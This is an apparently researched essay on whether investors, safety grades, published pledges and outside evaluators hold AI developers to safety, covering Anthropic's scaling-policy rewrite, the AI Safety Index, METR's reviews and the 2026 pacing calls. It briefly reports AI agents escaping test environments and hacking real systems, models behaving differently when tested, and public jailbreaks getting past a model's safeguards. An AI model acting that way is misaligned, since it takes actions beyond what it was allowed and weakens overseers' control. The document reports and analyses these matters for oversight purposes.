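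Amodei used the essay both to announce the delay and to propose a law that would let the government block dangerous models from any developer and control the pace of development. A slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, so investors could have disliked the delay and welcomed the proposal.

The rise makes it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a disaster. But if they thought it reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, or more than $12 billion, the effect would have been undetectable in a share price that was moving by 10% or more a day.

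### SpaceX and xAI

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, raised $85.7 billion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, even though it owns xAI, which had received failing grades in an independent review of AI companies' safety. If investors demanded safety, a developer with such a record should struggle to raise money. SpaceX's share sale was the largest on record until Anthropic's, which raised $93.5 billion.

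The similar totals do not mean that investors valued the two companies' approaches to safety equally. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, and anyone who wanted to own those businesses had to buy xAI with them, so an investor who thought xAI badly run might still have found SpaceX worth the price. Musk's personal following probably helped too.

xAI had also raised money from private investors around the time of the scandal over Grok's sexual images. That deal was more directly about AI, but investors often negotiate such deals for weeks or months, so some may have committed themselves before the scandal. They may also have expected Grok's users to stay, which turned out to be right. Private deals also have no daily price that could show how much less investors would have paid once they knew about the images.

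Both cases are still evidence against a strong version of the market argument, because a poor safety record did not prevent a developer, or its owner, from raising very large sums. The record may have increased the cost of that money, but neither case shows by how much.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Ceccarelli and Wang avoided some of these problems by studying many companies at once. They tested whether the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 led investors to mark down companies that were badly prepared for AI's social risks, such as data breaches, discrimination by algorithms and unsafe products. In their model, a company's chance of a serious incident is

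p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

where p₀ is the chance without AI, z is how heavily the company uses AI, and s is how well it manages social risks. Both z and s run from 0 to 1, and η sets how dangerous AI is for a badly managed company.

Suppose p₀ is 1%, η is 10% and a company uses AI as heavily as possible, so z is 1. Its chance of an incident is 7.4% if s is 0.2, 3.5% if s is 0.5 and 1.4% if s is 0.8. The first increase in s reduces the chance more than the second, and both reductions would be half as large if z were 0.5. In the model, badly managed companies also lose more when an incident happens. So if ChatGPT made investors take these risks more seriously, the shares of badly managed companies that used a lot of AI should have fallen most.

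The researchers could not observe s directly, so they used ESG ratings from before the launch. Their main sample contained about 1,830 listed American companies. For 1,168 of these, they could measure exposure to AI from employees' skills, the nature of their work and how much data the company held.

From the day before the launch to ten trading days after it, the lowest-rated fifth of companies had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with about 1% for the highest-rated fifth. After adjusting for industry, size and other characteristics, the lowest fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, while the better-rated groups did not differ detectably from the middle. Among companies with high exposure to AI, being in the lowest fifth was associated with a further loss of 4.8 percentage points. Ratings for privacy and data security were the most strongly linked to returns.

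Two other results suggest why prices moved. Options that pay out if a share crashes became more expensive for low-rated companies relative to others, but analysts did not cut their profit forecasts for these companies any more than for others. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for bearing the risk of a disaster, not that they expected lower profits. This would make it more expensive for a careless company to raise money, which is how investors are supposed to encourage safety.

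The timing weakens this evidence. In the three trading days around the launch, the link between ratings and returns was too weak to distinguish from chance. It became clear only over longer periods, and the main two-week period also included a Federal Reserve interest rate decision. ChatGPT's rapid growth became obvious over the following two months, so it is unclear how many investors were already thinking about its social risks in early December.

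ESG ratings are also an imperfect measure of how companies manage risk. Ceccarelli and Wang argue that ratings capture what companies do rather than what they say, but other researchers have found that many ratings follow promises more closely than performance. Ceccarelli and Wang did find that companies with higher ratings later had somewhat fewer cyberattacks and data breaches. This supports using the ratings for data security but is less informative about the other social risks. With ratings from another firm, Sustainalytics, the result was not statistically significant until Ceccarelli and Wang corrected for noise in the scores.

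Ceccarelli and Wang repeated the test on OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, which press reports linked to disagreements about safety. Low-rated companies again did worse, particularly those with high exposure to AI. A rating one standard deviation lower went with returns about 0.5 percentage points lower over a few days. The repeated pattern makes coincidence less likely, but the event is ambiguous because Altman's removal could have alarmed investors about AI or reassured them that a board would act on its concerns.

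Ceccarelli and Wang also followed share prices through 2023 and 2024. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought the lowest-rated fifth and bet against the highest-rated fifth gained about 55%, compared with about 16% among companies with less exposure. They interpret the larger gain as a reward for bearing AI risk, but it could also mean that investors had overreacted in 2022, or that these companies simply prospered. Only 211 companies had high exposure, and the researchers do not claim to have found a new kind of risk that markets price.

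Most importantly for AI developers, Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies, to separate the risks of using AI from the profits of building it. Their results therefore apply to businesses that might buy Claude or ChatGPT, not to Anthropic or OpenAI. Much of the harm, such as the cost of a data breach, also falls on the company itself. Investors' dislike of such losses does not show that they would pay a developer to protect people outside the company.

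### Shareholders who own everything

Some investors may have a financial reason to care about harm to strangers. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies loses money if one of them damages the rest. Suppose AI developers make up 2% of the fund's portfolio. Skipping safety tests would raise their value by 5%, but it would also create a 1% chance of a catastrophe that wipes them out and cuts the value of every other company by 30%.

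| | Expected change in wealth if developers skip the tests |
|---|---|
| Investor who owns only AI developers | +3.95% |
| Pension fund with 2% in AI developers | −0.22% |

The pension fund should therefore want the tests, while the specialist investor should not. This argument could matter a great deal for Anthropic, because index funds, which also invest across the whole market, may soon hold many of its shares.

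A developer's share price depends on what the share will earn, so damage to other companies reduces it only if the developer has to pay. Careless developers' shares will therefore not necessarily be cheaper. A pension fund that sells the share also remains exposed to a catastrophe through the rest of its portfolio. It would do better to keep the share and use its vote to demand more testing. But Anthropic's founders largely control the company, so outside shareholders have limited power to enforce such demands.

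Prices are even less useful as evidence about the worst outcomes. The State of AI, an online publication, points out that risk disclosure rules assume the worst that can happen to an investor is financial. Human extinction would leave nobody to collect on an investment or spend the money. Suppose a share will be worth $110 if humanity survives, and q is the chance of extinction. Ignoring interest, an investor who pays P gives up cash with an expected useful value of (1 − q) × P for a share with an expected useful value of (1 − q) × $110. These are equal when P is $110, whatever the value of q. The risk of extinction therefore does not affect the price, because keeping the cash offers no protection against it.

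Fear of extinction could still affect markets in other ways. People who expected the world to end soon might save less, which would raise interest rates and lower share prices generally, for careful and careless developers alike. Shareholders who want to survive also have a strong reason to vote for safety, even though they have no share-price incentive to do so.

Share prices can reflect the risk of smaller catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, if the developer would lose sales or have to pay damages. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its share price could reflect at most a fifth of the harm.

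## Safety grades and pledges: what AI companies did when promises became costly

A share price reflects investors' views on safety along with everything else they know about a company. Safety grades are meant to measure safety on its own, and several groups now publish them for AI developers. Developers have also made written promises about what they would do if their models became dangerous. In 2026 some of those promises looked expensive to keep, which tested whether developers would keep them.

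### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a new edition about twice a year. The indicators fall into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts test a model before release |
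| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmark scores, response to serious incidents |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the company's policy sets measurable danger thresholds |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that outperforms people |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

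The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

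| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F | 0.33 |

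The letter grades exaggerate small differences in score. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If five reviewers graded a domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had two of them each graded it one step higher. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B−, and xAI was 0.05 short of passing. The 2026 edition also had a new reviewer and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so some of the change in scores since winter may be due to changes in the index and not in the companies. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is too large to explain this way.

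### Documents and conduct

The four safety framework indicators, and most of the ten on information sharing, concern what a company publishes, signs or says in public. These two domains make up a third of the overall grade. The domain for current harms is closer to conduct, since it covers test results, safeguards and actual incidents. Most companies did better on information sharing:

| Company | Information sharing | Current harms |
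|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | C− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | D− |
| Mistral | D− | F |

The pattern resembles the ESG ratings that rose with disclosure whether or not a company polluted less, though reviewers may simply have been stricter about harms. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, were exceptions, with better grades for harms than for openness.

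Much of the evidence about conduct also comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how well companies guard their models against theft, because companies rarely disclose this. The institute would therefore give a poor grade to a company that worked carefully in secret, and wouldn't lower a good grade based on false reports until somebody exposed them.

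The grades also depend on the reviewers' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises developers who release their models for anyone to download and modify. Its business customers can add their own safety controls, which a grade for Mistral alone would not reflect. But other users can remove the controls, so reviewers who worry about misuse have a reason to mark Mistral down.

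Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them now answered it, whereas almost none had been interested at first. But answering a survey is a small change in behaviour, and xAI stopped answering in 2026.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks in that period, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so those deadlines explain Meta's improvement at least as well as a wish for a better grade does. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place after withdrawing its best-known safety promise, although the reviewers criticised the withdrawal and recommended reversing it. Carmakers redesigned cars to earn a fifth star from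 Euro NCAP, but there is no comparable case of an AI developer changing its models to earn a better grade.

### Two narrower scorecards

Some researchers have instead graded companies against their own promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

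A zero means a company had not shown it was keeping the promise, which is different from breaking it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But a customer who reads the promise can't tell whether a company is keeping its measures secret or neglecting them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only disclosure. It gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it makes available, on subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use its models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the indicators were harder and secretive companies joined the sample. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues found that the big frontier developers scored in the middle, and suggest that these companies disclose enough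 to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see no benefit in leading. If they are right, customers and investors were not rewarding openness beyond a minimum.

### Safety tests that measure capability

Safety benchmarks may reduce the need to trust a company's documents, because outsiders can run them on the model itself. To check what these benchmarks measure, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. It then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark tracked that score.

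Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work, and report a higher "safety" score. Some measures of bias correlated little with capability, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons because they knew more. The researchers recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

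MASK, a benchmark that some of the same researchers released in 2025, measures honesty separately from knowledge. It first elicits a model's beliefs, then pressures the model to contradict them. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so developers can't raise their MASK scores just by making models bigger.

xAI wrote this test into its safety framework in August 2025, and promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time. Gallagher describes the sequel in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to models for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A better benchmark made the first release easy to criticise, but it couldn't make xAI follow its own rule.

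*Safety Washing*, a 2026 framework for spotting superficial safety, covers the wider problem of models that look safer in testing than they are in use. It lists five ways this can happen and combines them into a rubric for auditors. Its evidence comes from others' published results, so it doesn't provide a new estimate of how often benchmarks mislead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first prominent safety framework, in September 2023. The policy made if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of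 more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the previous version of its safety policy with version 3.0. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the old commitments into plans the company will carry out whatever its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

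| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic pauses only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | A required level of protection, mostly still undefined | A list of planned measures, plus a standard recommended to the whole industry |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
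| Goals | Requirements | Also a public "roadmap" of goals that Anthropic can change |

Anthropic had loosened the policy before, each time with a technical rationale. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, and dropped a rule that testers must leave a sixfold safety margin. It said that frequent testing had crowded out better testing, and that nobody could yet justify a precise margin. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders.

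Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials didn't show that it was high. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. The most capable models would also need some protection that no single company could provide, Anthropic said, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

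Anthropic's central reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, they would lose their ability to do safety research and leave careless developers to set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider it was responding to "heightened competition" and weak regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also made an argument about honesty. In an account that Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had given in to it.

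Karnofsky's point is serious, because a promise with a very high C tempts a company to misread its own tests. Removing the promise reduces that temptation, but so would letting someone else interpret the tests. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had forced the company to stop. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, had "not yet arisen".

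Anthropic also changed its new goals. In May 2026 it dropped a planned goal on data retention and postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had moved staff to other security work. Despite dropping the retention goal, a month later it introduced the 30-day logs for Fable that some customers disliked. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions by 8 July.

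### If competitors don't have safeguards

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
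| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are evenly matched and one of them is careless. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and it closely resembles the market Anthropic described when explaining the change. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation applies.

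Other developers had reserved similar freedom earlier. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, keep its own protection stronger than the rival's, and announce the adjustment publicly, so critics would know when it used the clause. OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards after a rival's release, while Anthropic's new policy removes the duty to pause in advance. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework warned that one company's security measures do much less good if others don't adopt them. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own.

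A simple example shows why. Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause, and the numbers are the profit that one of them makes:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 60 | 10 |
| Company continues | 90 | 50 |

Each company earns more by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and earn 50 each, although they would earn 60 each if they paused together. Customers and investors could change this by rewarding a company that pauses, but the reward would have to be worth at least 40 to make pausing alone worthwhile. Alternatively, the companies could agree to pause together, but only if each could check that the other had stopped.

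Safety frameworks also weakened in practice without any formal change. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

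The same month, Google released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the model it reportedly ran on. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, then later said Google had done additional ones. Gallagher's cases come from the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for broken promises, so they show that lapses happen but not how common they are.

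### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They gave the same reason Anthropic had given in February: companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone.

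Some companies did briefly slow down on their own. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them during a British government test. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause, so it evidently didn't need the written pledge to do so. A public incident gave the company a reason to stop that it didn't have in February. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on safety standards, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

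On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers had to pace the most advanced models. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

The endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular speed. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The companies had also not agreed on what "slow" meant or on how much access to give embedded evaluators, who would be outsiders working inside the companies. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture". In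 *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, but note that the companies could in theory slow down at any time.

Pledges to slow development unsettled some startups that build on the companies' models, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A startup that has planned its product around next year's better model loses if that model comes late. For these buyers a safety pledge was a drawback, so it would have lowered R.

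Two months after the essay, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before. This didn't break a promise, because Amodei had called for everyone to slow down together. The training delay he announced on 30 November partly meets Sacks's challenge. But Anthropic chose the delay's date and length itself, so Adler's objection to ad hoc decisions applies too.

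### "Not a safe AI company"

By then Anthropic had lost some of its natural supporters. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety published on the eve of the share sale, accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It also said the company had quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

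More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nobel laureates and safety researchers, but also people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). These groups can't all have wanted Anthropic to be more cautious. Some probably objected more to its political influence or to what they saw as hypocrisy.

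The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, though "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which the company announced in a long public post. It is harder to judge from outside whether Anthropic is racing recklessly. Tegmark and David Krueger, one of the AI Safety Index's reviewers, both signed the statement four months after the index ranked Anthropic first. The statement and the ranking are compatible, since the best grade was a C+, but a customer who saw only the ranking would have got a much more favourable impression of the company.

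Amodei had answered several of the same criticisms in October, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed nine actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's mission. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model in February but did not make one generally available until June, and Amodei said it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point against it.

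Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions had serious downsides, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some items on Calvin's list better, including a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. He defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

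Ten days after the November statement, a company spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. The spokesperson restated the company's strategy but did not address the particular charges. Amodei's list is a better defence, because a careless company would have found the same decisions just as expensive and had less reason to make them. But the list also counts against the argument that markets reward safety, because if rivals win customers by advertising weaker biological safeguards, those customers are paying for less safety.

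### What the frameworks achieved

Anthropic's strategy was to start a "race to the top", in which one company's good example obliges others to follow. This partly happened. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons. Clare and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then required developers to have them, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for those laws. Frameworks are easier to copy than to invent, and legislators can more easily require what companies already do.

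The old policy also changed Anthropic's own conduct. The company says it developed better filters, which it activated in May 2025, because it needed to meet its third level of safeguards. The chemical companies in Responsible Care had no comparable requirement, since their code set no targets for results. The evidence for this effect comes mainly from Anthropic, but outsiders can test the filters by attacking them.

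Published frameworks also make it visible when a company retreats from its commitments. Critics could object to version 3.0 within days because they could compare it with the earlier text, and Anthropic lists its changes at the end of each version. A company that had never promised anything could have made the same decision unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the matter closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. That loss of trust is a kind of penalty, and it falls partly on other developers whose promises may be sincere.

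Visibility raises p, but a company has little to fear from exposure if its customers don't mind. In March 2026, the month after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Ramp recorded the company's largest monthly gain in business customers up to then. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon dominated the news in those weeks, so many customers may never have heard about the dropped promise, and some may have joined because of the dispute. If any customers left over the broken promise, they were too few to show up in the total.

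## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI developers

Critics could tell that Anthropic had weakened its scaling policy because both versions were public. Most safety claims are harder to check because the evidence is in unreleased models, training records and staff conversations. Letting outsiders see some of that evidence raises p, the chance of exposing a false claim. Government institutes, independent reviewers and evaluators embedded in a company already do some of this work, and reformers have proposed full audits against a published standard.

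### Government tests before release

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American equivalent is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test leading developers' models, often before release, but the companies take part voluntarily. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

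Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its knowledge of biology, its hacking and programming abilities, and its safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and in most cases the model answered requests it should have refused. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings in November. Other companies' models had the same weakness, but even if the result had been unusually bad, neither institute could have stopped the release.

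Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test AI models, so their testers lose no income by reporting a problem. These testers can also draw on secret weapons knowledge that companies lack. But the developer decides what to hand over, and outside testers usually get a nearly finished model, limited technical information and little time. The public often sees only a short summary of the results in the developer's report. A bad result can still lead a company to act. Anthropic paused some training in 2026 because of two incidents, one of which happened during a British government test.

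Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thinks that examining the finished model is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

- A model may do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
- The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and how it responds to warning signs.
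- A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test.

Apollo argues for embedded evaluators and cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The attack began too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, evaluates the most capable AI models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published evaluations since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and free use of the models.

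METR also reviews Anthropic's written risk assessments. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. An AI that could do researchers' jobs might advance AI development, or research useful for weapons, too quickly for people to control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to replacing even its entry-level researchers. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it considered the risk from those fields low for the time being too.

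Anthropic could not prove the first point with ordinary tests, because its models had already reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what METR received beyond the public report, including the survey questions, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of research.

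Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR had more serious objections to the survey itself. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% gave the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Such answers can't establish that a risk is very low. Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, and the survey's wording may have encouraged people to rule out the danger. METR also distrusts people's estimates of how AI affects their own work. In its 2025 experiment, experienced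 programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Anthropic's reasoning also had a gap. If AI ran every experiment and people only chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without AI replacing all the researchers.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but considered Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

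METR wrote an updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would make two corrections to its report. Anthropic would make clear that one employee had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%.

These are improvements to a document, and the review could not have affected the release of Opus 4.6, which was already on sale when METR received the private material on 6 March. METR published its findings nine weeks later, on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

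Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed it without redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of the August risk report under similar terms, and Anthropic again removed nothing. But a reviewer who knows the company has a veto may soften a criticism without being asked.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally.

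### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access to private evidence mattered more in a later dispute with Anthropic. The public version of the August risk report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor was important because it is a threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a developer reaches the threshold when its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

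*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was much less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

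The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But it hid how close the company was to its own threshold, which only someone who read the private version could have discovered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

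Anthropic's share prospectus was also more cautious than the August report, warning that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already met it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and promised that Anthropic would start immediately.

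Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

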